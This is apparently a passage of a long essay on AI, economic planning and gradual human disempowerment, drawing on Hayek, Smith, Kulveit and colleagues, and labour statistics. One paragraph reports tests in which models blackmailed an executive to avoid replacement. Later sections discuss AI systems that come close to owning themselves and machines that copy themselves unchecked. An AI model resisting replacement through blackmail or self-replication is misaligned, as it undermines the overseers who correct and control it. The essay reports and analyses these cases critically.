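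Some results are unpredictable because people influence one another. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025) presents a working paper by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on the limits of AI in prediction and planning. An experiment by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) shows one such limit. More than 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download them. The researchers divided the visitors who could see download counts into eight separate groups. A song that became a hit in one group could do badly in another, although the best songs seldom did badly and the worst seldom did well. Tastes alone did not determine the ranking, so better data about them would not have made it predictable. Planning is still possible, because a planner can wait for a hit and then supply more copies, as a shop would.

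Robson and Tosi argue in *AI and Political Economy* that a planning AI would have to track the relevant thoughts of every person in the world in real time. That standard is too high, since the market doesn't meet it either. Their more persuasive objection is that the AI would have to predict other AI systems that were also predicting it. Galanis's traders had trouble making such predictions about only two others. The difficulty would shrink if one planner controlled all the systems, but then no independent system could correct its mistakes.

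Davidson also argues that companies can plan internally only because they can see market prices outside the company. Mises had conceded the same about state-owned firms in a market economy. Walmart plans its shelves centrally, but it buys its goods and hires its staff in markets where other firms bid for them. If one company took over more of the economy, it would have fewer outside prices to guide it, though nobody knows how many it needs.

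These arguments are strongest against a plan for everything. A reader commenting on the Cosmos Institute essay accepts them but notes that a human body is far more centralised than an ant colony, though neither has a central planner. AI could make an economy much more like a body while leaving it with some markets.

### Honest reports and the choice of aims

Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, accepts that AI strengthens the case for some planning, but thinks comprehensive planning would still face two old difficulties: people would have reasons to mislead the planner, and somebody would have to choose the plan's objective.

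Albrecht illustrates the first difficulty with a road. If people have to pay what they say it is worth to them, they will say they don't care about roads. Economists know ways to give people a reason to be honest. Suppose the official with one tonne of tin asks for sealed bids, gives the tin to the highest bidder and charges him the second-highest bid. The solder maker honestly bids 150 and pays 115. A bid of 200 would not reduce what he pays, and a bid of 110 would lose him the tin. The auction encourages honesty because the winner has to give up money, so the official is using a price again.

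AI helps planners more with checking what managers tell them than with asking for information. Hayek said in 1940 that inspectors could not tell whether a pump that cost 90 could have been made for 70. An AI system with records from a thousand pump factories might be able to. But managers could also use AI to write convincing explanations for high costs. And they can meet a target without doing what the planner wanted. A Soviet humour magazine once printed a cartoon of a factory that met its monthly nail quota, set by weight, with one enormous nail.

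Honest people also leave things out. Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, describes a software developer who knows that a system keeps data for 72 hours after a user deletes it. She sees this as a technical compromise and does not realise that a manager would see it as a privacy issue. An AI that reads all the company's code could find the delay, but only if somebody had thought to make it look for such things.

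A planning AI might itself mislead people. Robson and Tosi cite tests in which models tried to blackmail an executive in 80 to 90% of runs to avoid being replaced. Researchers designed those tests to leave the models few other options, so the figure does not predict how often a planning AI would do this. The results are still a reason not to let the planner check its own reports.

Choosing the objective is the harder of Zou's two difficulties. When the planners in Lange's scheme counted a tractor as worth 5 instead of 3, the plan no longer included any looms. A better computer would reach that plan faster but wouldn't help decide whether 5 was the right number. An AI system could interview millions of people about tractors and looms, which no Soviet ministry could have done. But farmers and weavers would still disagree, and somebody would have to decide how much weight to give each group.

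A market is not neutral either, because a weaver with no money has no influence on how many looms people make. Lange's combination of more equal incomes and free choice in the shops remains a reasonable answer for bread and shoes, but it doesn't help with a railway that will serve people not yet born.

### Models as condensed human knowledge

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans say they think it is a mistake to treat large models mainly as intelligent agents. They compare the models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what many others have learned. The price of tin condenses what traders know about it into one number, and a language model condenses an enormous amount of text into its parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. Both lose most of the detail, and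 their users seldom know whose knowledge they are using.

The comparison explains how a model can give a café owner the skills of marketers she has never met, but it has limits. The price of tin moves when a mine floods because traders who know about the flood can profit from it. A model's parameters stay fixed after training, though it can search for recent news. A company also chooses the training text and corrects the model's behaviour, so a model contains much more design than a market price does.

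The people who supply the knowledge have different incentives too. A trader who learns about the flood early profits, while someone who answers a programming question on a public website usually gets thanks, and may lose readers once a model can give the answer. One study found that activity on Stack Overflow, the largest such site, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT appeared, relative to similar sites whose users had less access to it. Grossman and Stiglitz had found a similar problem with prices.

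If Farrell and his co-authors are right, a planner with a large model would be relying on a record of what people learned while making their own decisions. If a plan replaced those decisions, the record would stop growing and the model would slowly go out of date.

Their view fits some systems better than others. In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Developers now also train language models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and the models learn methods that they did not simply copy from text. Both kinds of training work because a program can check whether it has won the game or solved the problem. For a planner deciding how many biscuits to make, the only check is whether people want them.

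## What happens to an undirected economy when human labour and choices drop out

An economy could stay as decentralised as Hayek wanted and still have very little for people to do. Every biscuit factory, shipper and household could keep its own budget and trade on its own account while AI agents did the work and the bargaining. Smith and Hayek both explained how an economy that nobody directs can benefit people, with people supplying the labour and making the decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the benefit depends on this human input and would shrink as people contributed less.

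### Why economies have served people

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees it. They call this alignment, a word AI researchers usually apply to a single AI system that does what people intend. In their example, people in rich countries can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, agricultural scientists, transport workers and baristas are all trying to earn a living. Smith made the same point with a woollen coat, but Kulveit and colleagues add that the customer has money for coffee mainly because he can do work that somebody will pay for. Markets have no ethical limits of their own, and human trafficking persists because people pay for it.

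People influence an economy partly on purpose. Workers strike, shoppers boycott a company or pay more for goods they approve of, and some people choose their industry on principle. Kulveit and colleagues think the economy's dependence on human labour and thinking matters more than this deliberate influence. Someone who buys coffee isn't trying to influence agriculture, but farmers grow coffee because millions of people buy it. The paper counts consumer choice as deliberate control in one place and as implicit influence in another, apparently depending on whether the buyer has the wider economy in mind. Kulveit and colleagues think it is easy to underrate the economy's dependence on people because no economy has ever existed without it.

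If machines did the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence would weaken. A strike achieves little against an employer whose machines can take over the work. A company that few people are willing to work for could use AI instead, and a boycott would hurt less if consumers accounted for less of the company's sales. With earlier machines such as calculators, somebody still had to know what to calculate, but AI may take over that part too.

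Firms could replace people without wanting to weaken anyone's influence. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to faster rivals. A skilled worker takes years to train, whereas a developer can copy an AI system for the cost of the computers that run it. Employers owe workers a minimum wage, safe conditions and social contributions, but have few such duties for machines. If people expect machines to take over a job, they and their employers will spend less on training for it, which makes the replacement more likely.

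The remaining claims are about how the damage could spread. Markets already reward some things that harm people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively. The pricing programs in Calvano's simulations, for example, learned to overcharge. Governments and public opinion may not correct this, because companies can use their money to influence both, as the tobacco industry did for decades. If the economy, the state and culture all drifted in the same direction, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and in the worst case to feed themselves. Kulveit and colleagues call this disempowerment. They think it could be permanent and could happen without any person or AI system planning it.

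Successful strikes are evidence that labour gives people influence. There is much less support for the claim that people would lose nearly all of that influence if their labour were no longer needed. Kulveit and colleagues describe plausible mechanisms for such a loss but do not estimate how strong they are. The size of the loss would depend largely on who owns the machines.

### Wages and consumer spending

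Kulveit and colleagues use two US statistics to show how much an economy depends on people. Consumer spending is about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, and they describe labour's share of GDP as "remarkably stable" at around 60% for over a century.

Consumer spending was still 68.2% of GDP in September 2025, almost the same as a year earlier, according to the official data in YCharts' *US Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2026). The labour share has been less stable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives a preliminary estimate of 53.0% for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share was 65% in the early 1950s, according to Indeed Hiring Lab.

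This series covers only nonfarm businesses, which produce about three quarters of GDP, so the 53% is not directly comparable with the 60% that Kulveit and colleagues cite. But workers' share of all the income generated in the American economy, a broader measure, has also fallen. Their pay and benefits fell from a peak of about 58% of that income in 1970 to 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times.

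Economists attribute the long decline in the labour share to cheaper computing, foreign competition, weaker unions and the rise of a few very productive companies. The decline shows that the labour share can fall a long way, but it began decades before AI agents existed, so it is not evidence that they are pushing people out of the economy.

Workers can receive a smaller share of output while earning more. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose by 2.1% and hourly compensation, which includes benefits, rose by 1.0% after inflation, but average hourly earnings were growing more slowly than prices. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified graph of a possible future in which wages rise while machines take over the first tasks, then collapse before machines take over the last. If that is right, rising wages are weak evidence against their argument, but a theory that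 fits both rising and falling wages is hard to test.

Consumer spending can make up a large share of GDP even when the economy serves people badly. FRED's *Shares of gross domestic product* (2025) lists it at 74% in 1929 and 81.8% in 1932, during the Depression, when investment had collapsed but people still had to buy food. But consumer spending includes money that people did not earn by working, which the labour share leaves out. American households already pay for part of what they consume from dividends, rents, pensions and borrowing.

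### Smith's estate with machines

Smith's landlord had 1,000 sacks of grain, ate 20 and paid 10 to each of 98 households for their work. Suppose he can now replace 90 of the households with machines that each do one household's work and burn 2 sacks of grain a year as fuel. The machines burn 180 sacks, the other 8 households still earn 80, and the landlord still eats 20. The remaining 720 sacks no longer reach anyone as wages.

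Two premises of Smith's argument still hold, because the landlord can eat no more than before and still wants a palace. But he no longer needs much of other people's labour to get it. He can't eat the 720 sacks, but he can burn them to run another 360 machines, which would give him almost five times as much labour as he had before. That would use up the whole harvest and leave 90 households without food.

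Those households cannot get their jobs back by accepting lower pay. A household needs about 5 sacks to survive, and the landlord won't pay more than 2 for work that a machine can do for 2. They could offer services he prefers to get from a person, such as music or nursing, and perhaps the 8 remaining households already do this. But then 98 households would compete for 8 jobs, and the pay might fall below 10 sacks.

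Economists often reply that people will always have something to sell, because an owner with a limited number of machines gains by using them where they have the greatest advantage and leaving the other work to people. This is true, and it would help the households if machines were scarce. But it only guarantees that someone will pay something for their work, which may be less than 5 sacks.

A kinder landlord could keep everyone on, but a neighbour who automated would have 720 more sacks to spend each year and could buy land whenever the kinder landlord had to sell some. Kulveit and colleagues expect such competition to displace those who resist automating.

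### Shares, a grant or neither

After wages and fuel, the estate has 740 sacks left, including the 20 that the owner eats. What happens to the 90 households depends on who has a claim to those sacks.

Suppose the households own shares in the estate. To survive, they need 450 sacks between them, which would take about 61% of the shares. With 97%, they could have 8 sacks each and leave the landlord his 20. They could not get back to 10 sacks each, because the machines burn part of the harvest, but they would no longer have to work for their food. With a majority of the shares, they could also vote on how to use the land.

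However, households need to own shares before they lose their jobs, because afterwards they will have no wages to buy them with. A family that has to sell its shares during an illness may never be able to buy them back. *Gradual Disempowerment* mentions capital ownership as one way people might still benefit from growth, but doesn't discuss how people without capital would get it.

A government could instead tax the owner's 740 sacks at 61% and give each household 5. The households would eat as much as if they owned 61% of the shares, but they would depend on the government to collect the tax every year. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this only moves the problem to the government. Governments have needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave them a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. A government funded by the profits of AI would have less reason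 to do so. They compare it to "rentier states", which are funded largely by income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. The government would have power over people who depended on it for food. Ferguson warned that a ruler can take back whatever liberty his subjects hold as a favour.

The comparison with oil states is not conclusive. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. In most rich democracies, many pensioners live largely on public money, and politicians are careful not to offend them because they vote. But in both cases the state still relies on people to staff its offices, police and army, and these people can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues think machines could take over much of this work too. Elections might continue, but a government that ignored the result would have less to fear. No country has yet been in this position,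 so history offers little evidence of how likely that outcome is.

If the 90 households have no shares and no grant, the owner decides where the 720 sacks go. The households may leave, live on charity, or farm land of their own. If they have enough land, they can grow food and trade with one another as if the machines did not exist.

People who only rent land may lose it to a higher bidder. Suppose a field yields 10 sacks of grain. A household that farms it has to eat 5, so it can pay at most 5 in rent. Someone who farms it with a machine that burns 2 sacks as fuel can pay up to 8. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems may outcompete people in this way for land, energy and raw materials, and that necessities could become unaffordable in an economy that looks rich.

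They call this absolute disempowerment and distinguish it from relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have less influence. Suppose better machines raise the harvest to 10,000 sacks and each of the 98 households receives 20, twice what it ever earned. Their combined share would fall from 98% of the harvest to about a fifth. Everyone would be better fed, but most of the grain would go to purposes the households had no part in choosing. Kulveit and colleagues regard this as a serious loss even if nobody's standard of living falls. Many people might accept it, at least if they could be sure of receiving 20 sacks again the next year.

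### Whose knowledge, aims and budgets are in the price

Hayek's tin example holds up better than Smith's estate example because the price system doesn't need buyers to be human. If AI agents ordered tin with the same limits as the three manufacturers, a rise in its price would still free some for buyers willing to pay more, as Gode and Sunder's random programs suggest. But in Hayek's example, the limits came from people who knew their own circumstances and served customers with wages to spend. Machines could replace some of this without changing the rest, as the table shows.

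| Who buys | Whose knowledge sets the limit | Whose aims count | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayek's manufacturers | The manufacturers' | Their customers' | Mostly the customers' wages |
| Agents that follow a human principal who still works | Increasingly the agents' | The principal's and his customers' | Mostly wages |
| Agents for owners who no longer work | Mostly the agents' | The owners' | Profits, rents and the sale of assets |
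| Firms that trade mainly with other automated firms | The firms' AI systems' | The owners', if they still direct the firms | The firms' own sales |

If the biscuit-tin maker uses an AI agent to buy his tin and his customers still have jobs, little has changed. The agent may have better information than he did about the price of cardboard, but the most it can offer for tin still depends on how much households want biscuits and what they can pay.

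The aims can change without anyone noticing, though. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI might increasingly choose a business's staff and suppliers, and recommend what consumers buy. Suppose a household lets an agent order its groceries and eats whatever arrives. A biscuit factory then learns what the agent picked and adapts its biscuits to agents. The household might have preferred a kind it never saw. If it pays attention, it can easily correct this by complaining or changing agents. That is much harder for a bank with millions of trades a day, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could closely oversee AI work on such a scale.

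Even if agents perfectly obeyed owners who no longer work, prices would still change a great deal. Suppose that most households lose their wages and own no shares. The biscuit-tin maker's customers can now pay less, so the most he can afford for tin falls from 105 to 60. The solder maker can still pay 150, because people who own shares are buying computers. Every tonne of tin would still go to the highest bidder. The price system would be working as Hayek described, with no shortage or surplus to show that many people had dropped out of it.

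Firms that trade mainly with other automated firms could go further. A mine might sell tin to a maker of circuit boards, which go into mining robots that the mine then buys. If the owners spend the profits, the mine is ultimately working for them. If the firms reinvest everything, the loop can grow for years without making anything that a person uses. If such firms began as a tenth of an economy and grew by 10% a year while the rest did not grow, they would make up more than half of it after 24 years. Meanwhile, they would be bidding against the biscuit-tin maker for tin.

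Companies already reinvest profits, and shareholders let them because they hope for larger dividends later. If machines came to dominate the economy, owners might never claim those dividends, or might lose the practical ability to. Kulveit and colleagues also mention that some AI systems may "effectively own themselves". The law doesn't recognise an AI system as an owner, but a trust can own a company. If the trust's rules required it to reinvest all its income and its trustee always followed an AI system's advice, the system would come close to owning itself.

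Such a loop would partly show up in official statistics, because robots and factories that firms buy from one another count as investment. If these purchases grew much faster than consumer spending, consumer spending would fall as a share of GDP, which had not happened by September 2025. The figures don't record whether people chose what they bought or left the choice to an agent. Data on profits and wages are more relevant to the case of owners who live without working, though most Americans who own shares still have jobs.

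### Owners still direct demand

A defender of markets could say that Kulveit and colleagues exaggerate, because machines don't want goods for themselves. Every purchase is made for an owner who wants something, and firms that produce nothing their owners want are wasting the owners' money. On this view, automation changes who has the money, as inheritance and taxes do, but leaves the economy under human control.

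This is a good reply to the idea that an automated economy would necessarily serve nobody. As long as people own the firms and can replace their managers, they have a reason and a way to stop a pointless loop. The reply is less reassuring about which people the economy would serve. On the automated estate, one household out of 99 decides what happens to 740 of the 1,000 sacks. Before automation, the landlord already had great power because he decided what the others worked on. But they had 980 sacks to spend as they pleased, and he could not have his palace without paying them.

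Ownership in the United States is more widely spread than this. Hindustan Times notes that rising share prices have added to many workers' retirement accounts. These workers would receive some of the gains from automation. But workers without shares have no direct claim on before-tax corporate profits, which reached a record 13.2% of domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, up from an average of 9% in the year before the pandemic.

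The reply also assumes that owners know roughly what firms do for them. Someone whose pension fund holds shares in a thousand companies has little idea even now. He relies on fund managers and company directors to look after his interests, and on competition and the law to discipline them. If AI systems took over the managers' work, he would rely on them in the same way, but would find it harder to tell whether they were looking after his interests.

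### Hayek's minimum income

Hayek had an answer to the hunger of the 90 households. In *The Road to Serfdom*, he accepted that a rich society could guarantee everyone enough food, shelter and clothing to preserve their health and capacity to work. In the second and third volumes of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1976 and 1979), he defended a uniform minimum income, provided outside the market, for anyone who could not earn enough in it. He thought this was a necessary part of a large society, where people can no longer rely on the small group they were born into.

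This was consistent with his rejection of social justice. A government can guarantee everyone the same minimum income without deciding what a nurse or a miner deserves. It can leave prices and wages alone and pay the difference when someone's income falls below that minimum.

Hayek had in mind a floor for a minority. If 2 of the 98 households on Smith's original estate fell ill, giving each of them 5 sacks would take about 1% of the harvest. On the automated estate, a floor of 5 sacks for 90 households takes 450 of the 820 sacks that people still receive as wages or profit, or 55%.

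That conflicts with the tax rule Hayek proposed in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), that the highest rate of direct tax should be no higher than the share of national income the government takes in taxes. If the government takes 55%, nobody can pay more than 55%, so everyone with an income has to pay exactly that. The 8 households that still work would keep 4.5 sacks each, less than the households that don't, so the estate could not have both his floor and his tax rule.

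A grant would help with hunger, and if the 90 households spent their 450 sacks as they liked, their wants would also affect prices again and the biscuit-tin maker would have customers. The larger the grant, the more influence they would have. At Hayek's minimum, they would influence mainly the cheapest goods.

Their political position is harder to protect. In the same book, Hayek suggested that reasonable people could argue for denying the vote to everyone who received public charity, so that they could not vote themselves more, though he did not propose this himself. This might have seemed minor when few people needed charity. On the automated estate, it would take the vote from 90 of 99 households, which have little other means of protecting the grant.

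### Would nobody object?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if people noticed what was happening and tried to stop it, each attempt would meet pressure from the other systems. If voters wanted to protect jobs, for example, companies that profited from automation could spend some of the profits on changing the law or public opinion.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such gradual scenarios leave out most of what happens when a technology threatens people. In his view, they assume that technological progress continues uninterrupted and that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. They include feedback that reinforces the trend but not feedback that would slow it. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of a new technology to an open door, which people still have to decide to walk through.

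The criticism is strongest where Kulveit and colleagues treat competition as nearly irresistible. There are already signs of the opposing feedback Jedlička has in mind. According to the Hindustan Times article, frustration with pay that lagged behind prices contributed to the Democrats' large gains in the 2026 midterm elections. Jason Draho, an investment strategist at the bank UBS, expected that politics would "start to push back" if the workers' share kept falling sharply. On the estate, the 90 hungry households would likewise resist if the landlord burned 720 sacks.

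But Jedlička's clearest example of the assumption comes from a different paper, by Ishizaki and Sugiyama, whose model explicitly allows for "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. Kulveit and colleagues do not make that assumption so explicitly, and they discuss measures that might slow or prevent disempowerment. They also consider the effect of people's expectations, as in their point about training for doomed jobs. They do not, however, estimate how strong opposition would have to be to succeed.

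Opposition would not necessarily succeed, or improve matters if it did. Jedlička expects that the anticipation of advanced AI could cause serious conflict before the technology arrives. People who can still strike, and whose taxes the government needs, are in a stronger position to demand shares or a grant than people who have already lost their jobs. If Jedlička is right, a smooth decline is therefore less likely, and Kulveit and colleagues' argument is a reason for the opposition to begin early.

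### How far American firms have adopted AI

Only 17% to 20% of American firms used AI between mid-December 2025 and early May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and 20% to 23% expected to be using it within six months. These expectations deserve some weight because firms forecast their own use fairly well in 2025. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% said at the start of that year that they would adopt AI in the next six months, and roughly that share were using it by the summer.

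The two years' figures aren't comparable, however. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services". It now asks about "any of its business functions", so a bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements would count. Some of the apparent growth since early 2025 therefore comes from the broader question.

Large firms use AI much more than small ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that these firms employed 32% of workers. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50% to 60% used it. But the paper also finds that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most commonly sales.

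These surveys count a firm as using AI whether an employee asks a chatbot for advice or an agent places orders without human approval. Most of the argument about disempowerment depends on that difference. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring it by tracking what fraction of major company decisions AI systems mainly make and how much money the systems spend without supervision.

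## Whether humanity can lose control it never had

Many people fear that AI will take control of society away from humanity. A sceptic could answer that nobody has ever steered society as a whole, so humanity has no such control to lose. Ferguson and Hayek seem to support the sceptic's premise, since they argued that nobody planned the institutions people live by. Modern writers have defended it too, mostly without drawing the sceptic's conclusion.

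### The claim that nobody was ever in control

The economist Robin Hanson comes close to the sceptic's position in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), where he argues that our descendants were never going to share our values, with or without AI. He assumes that human cultures can take very different forms, and that over the past 100,000 years they have changed about as fast as technology and the economy. He also expects technology and the economy to change more than fifty times faster within a century or so. At fifty times the speed, a thousand years of cultural change would take twenty. Many people would then live alongside more powerful descendants whose values they found alien.

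Hanson asks whether the future will match present values, not whether anybody controls it. Ben Garfinkel addresses control directly in *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI*. He writes that nobody decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, that slavery would become common or that social hierarchies would become stricter. He thinks no generation gets to choose the future while competition is strong or societies drift at random. Ashworth puts the premise that humanity lacks control in his title, *Humanity Does Not Steer But Should Enjoy the Ride*. Hanson's *Look Hard Then Steer Slightly* allows for a little steering and advises people to work out what future they would get if they did nothing.

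Hanson and Garfinkel both accept that people could lose something to AI. Garfinkel thinks AI could lead to a bad and alienating future, and objects only to calling this a loss of control over the future. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson says that even people rich enough to live comfortably might no longer be at the centre of running civilisation. That would be a change only if people are at the centre now. Hanson is less troubled by this than many critics, as long as AI systems earn their positions under the rules that now decide which people run things.

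### Farming, ozone and reactors

The spread of farming is the best evidence that nobody controls humanity's course. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi explains that farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Early farmers were also worse fed and more often ill. Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi points out that nobody chose it for humanity. Each band could decide only for itself, and one that refused to farm risked losing its land.

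The treaty that protects the ozone layer is a clear example of humanity taking control of a global problem. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut production. They restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a country had less to gain by refusing to sign. They tightened the limits several times, and in 2016 they extended them to a group of substitutes that were warming the climate. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about the middle of this century.

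This was steering, because governments compared two outcomes for the whole world, chose one, and corrected their course when they learned more. It was unusually easy because only a few companies made most of the CFCs and they soon found replacements. Cutting emissions from coal and oil has been much harder.

Assadi also mentions constitutions, some of which have lasted although they do not seem to make a country more competitive. John Adams predicted in 1787 that America's new institutions would not wholly wear out for thousands of years. The delegates in Philadelphia chose a form of government and a procedure for amending it, but not the railways or factories that later governments had to deal with. They also protected slavery, which Americans ended only after a civil war.

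Hanson gives another example of partial control. He says that fifty years ago the public saw a future of nuclear energy with unusual clarity and "basically voted no". He regrets this, because he thinks people would have voted against most of the changes that we now call progress if they had understood what was coming. But a public that could reject nuclear energy had some control over technology, though not full control, since people who opposed reactors didn't necessarily want the coal that power stations burned instead.

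People may find it harder to pass on their values than their institutions. *Can we influence the values of our descendants*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds no strong effect of past values in the studies it reviews, though it acknowledges that customs such as Christmas have survived. A reader of Garfinkel's post offers vegetarianism as a counterexample, since it has been much more common in India than in China for centuries. Garfinkel agrees that such differences can last but thinks technology and economic change matter more over thousands of years.

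People have sometimes steered particular things, usually through governments that could enforce agreements, though nobody has steered a change as large as the move to farming. If AI weakened governments' ability to enforce agreements, people would lose some control that they really have.

### Losing a chance

Humanity can lose the chance to control its future even if it has never had that control. Garfinkel suggests that humanity may have a rare opportunity to take control by coordinating and then making some arrangements permanent, and that it could miss this opportunity if it handles AI badly. One of his readers goes further and says the arrival of AI may be the "first and last opportunity" to take control.

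Assadi explains why the opportunity might be new. Stone Age people could not have agreed on a worldwide policy about farming, because they had no way to reach one another. Assadi also thinks advanced AI could help a civilisation keep to a decision. Books lose detail and go missing, and leaders die and their successors disagree with them. An AI system could copy its instructions exactly, need not age, and might be reset if its goals drifted. *The Choice Transition* suggests that once deliberate steering had enough influence, it might keep that influence for ever.

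Garfinkel observes in a note that losing this chance would be bad only if the people who got control would choose a better future than the one that would come about anyway. If the European governments of 1700 had been able to permanently set the world's institutions, they would have kept slavery.

### Running one's own affairs

Garfinkel compares a hunter-gatherer with someone in the film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in a simulated world. The person in the film may have almost as much control over the long-run future as the hunter-gatherer did, but has much less control over his own life. The sceptical argument leaves out this kind of loss. People with no control over the long-run future can still decide where to live, whom to marry and what work to do, and they can lose that control.

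*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) describes how people might give up such decisions voluntarily. Modern life presents more choices than anyone can think through. Someone who refuses help from AI may become ineffective, especially if he competes with people who accept it. Koralus fears that accepting it could lead to "autocomplete for life", in which the priorities behind a person's choices are no longer his own.

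Koralus gives the example of a retirement plan. If an employer enrols all its staff unless they opt out, more of them will save than if each had to sign up, although everyone has the same options. He thinks such defaults can be acceptable in particular cases. He is much more worried about AI systems that frame a large part of everyone's decisions, which he says could become a soft form of totalitarianism.

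The evidence that framing can influence people's choices is mixed. Koralus cites a 2022 analysis that found no effect of such interventions after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. But an agent that buys insurance for someone makes the choice itself, so it does not need to influence the person's decision.

Delegation can also give people more control. A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer might use an AI agent to dispute an illegal rent increase. People can usually take a decision back from an agent, but that becomes difficult if they have forgotten how to make it, or if the landlord's AI agent will negotiate only with other agents. Koralus wants developers to build AI that asks questions and helps users reach their own judgments. This would preserve people's ability to decide, but many users would probably prefer a quick answer.

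### Strike, exit and revolt

People who cannot direct a society can often stop it from working. In the sixteenth century, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie asked where a tyrant got enough eyes to spy on his subjects, if not from the subjects themselves.

In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, chancellor of Germany. The elected government fled, and the unions called a general strike. Millions stopped work, Berlin lost most of its water, gas and electricity, and many civil servants refused to carry out Kapp's orders. He gave up after four days. The strikers had no common plan for Germany's future but were united in opposing Kapp. People can also refuse for worse reasons, and the coup had succeeded at first partly because army commanders would not fire on the rebels.

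If machines had run the power stations and the ministries, a strike could not have turned off the lights, and Kapp would have needed only someone who could give the machines orders. Designers might have built the machines to reject unlawful orders, but then Germany would have depended on the designers. Partial automation could leave fewer people able to mount an effective strike. If machines replaced every clerk but no power station operators, a few thousand operators could still paralyse a country, but a government could try to buy their loyalty.

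Leaving has worked as a protest as well as an escape. According to Roman tradition, the plebeians walked out of the city in 494 BC and refused to fight until the patricians gave them officials of their own, the tribunes. Rome needed them as soldiers. If the patricians had had an army of machines, they could have let the plebeians go. Leaving would still have helped the plebeians if they had found land to live on, but it would have put no pressure on Rome.

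Revolt also depends on rulers needing other people's cooperation. David Hume wrote in 1741 that force is always on the side of the governed, because they are many and their rulers few. Even a sultan who drove his subjects like animals, he added, had to lead his guards by their opinion of him. Guards can change their minds, as many soldiers did in Russia in February 1917. A ruler whose guards were machines would not need anyone's good opinion, as long as the machines obeyed him.

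Hanson argues in Quillette that people refrain from seizing one another's property mainly because they fear punishment and disapproval, and because a successful seizure could encourage another in which they would be the victims. Working adults could overpower the retired and take their savings, but they don't. He thinks similar incentives could restrain AI systems. Such restraint would help people who own property but do little for those who have only their labour. The comparison is also doubtful, because most workers expect to become retirees themselves, and AI systems have no such prospect. A group can also respect property among its own members while taking it from outsiders, as European settlers in America did when they enforced one another's title deeds on land they had taken from Native Americans.

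Different kinds of delegation to AI remove different powers. Someone who gives an agent his shopping list loses a little control over his own affairs but keeps his power to strike. If a company automates his job, he loses that power, even if he never uses an agent at home. People lose their last check on a government when it can do without human soldiers, police and officials. Kulveit and colleagues describe these losses as gradual, which makes each one easier to accept. Even the powers people keep are of little use if they stop paying attention, as Ferguson warned about passive citizens.

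### Hayek's gardener and rules for agents

Hayek's answer was to set rules and leave the outcome open. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, he told economists that they had encouraged governments to adopt the policies that were then causing inflation. He argued that because policymakers can never know enough to produce a particular result, they should act like gardeners, who provide the right conditions for plants to grow, rather than shape society as a craftsman shapes an object.

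Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, suggest what conditions markets might need if many of the traders were machines. Markets rely on rules that people seldom notice, such as rules for establishing who somebody is. The Chinese state of Qin made its people take surnames so that it could tax them, and in ancient Athens only registered citizens could own land or enforce contracts in court. AI agents have no such legal identity, so a seller who makes a contract with one may not know whom to sue if the agent breaks it.

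One solution is to register every agent to a person or company that is responsible for whatever it does. But Hadfield and Koh point out that the law seldom holds people responsible for harm they could not have foreseen or prevented. The owner of an agent told to make a million dollars may not foresee much of what it does. Another solution is to treat agents as legal persons, like corporations, and make them hold assets that a court can seize. The threat of seizure would deter only agents designed to avoid losing those assets.

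Another question is how long a record of an agent's misconduct should last. A permanent ban may be excessive after one accident, and agents may learn to falsify their records. Governments might license agents for work such as law or finance, as they license doctors.

A model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes, which Hadfield and Koh describe, illustrates what a licence might prevent. Machines in the model can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some faulty machines copy themselves faster than they should, and buyers cannot reliably tell them from the others. The faulty ones take over, until machines produce only more machines and people consume nothing. An accurate test for the fault would prevent this, but a test that missed some faulty machines might only delay it. If inspectors missed one, nobody checked its copies, and the number doubled every year, there would be about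 a thousand after ten years. The model is deliberately extreme, but it shows that a rule would have to stop faulty machines from multiplying.

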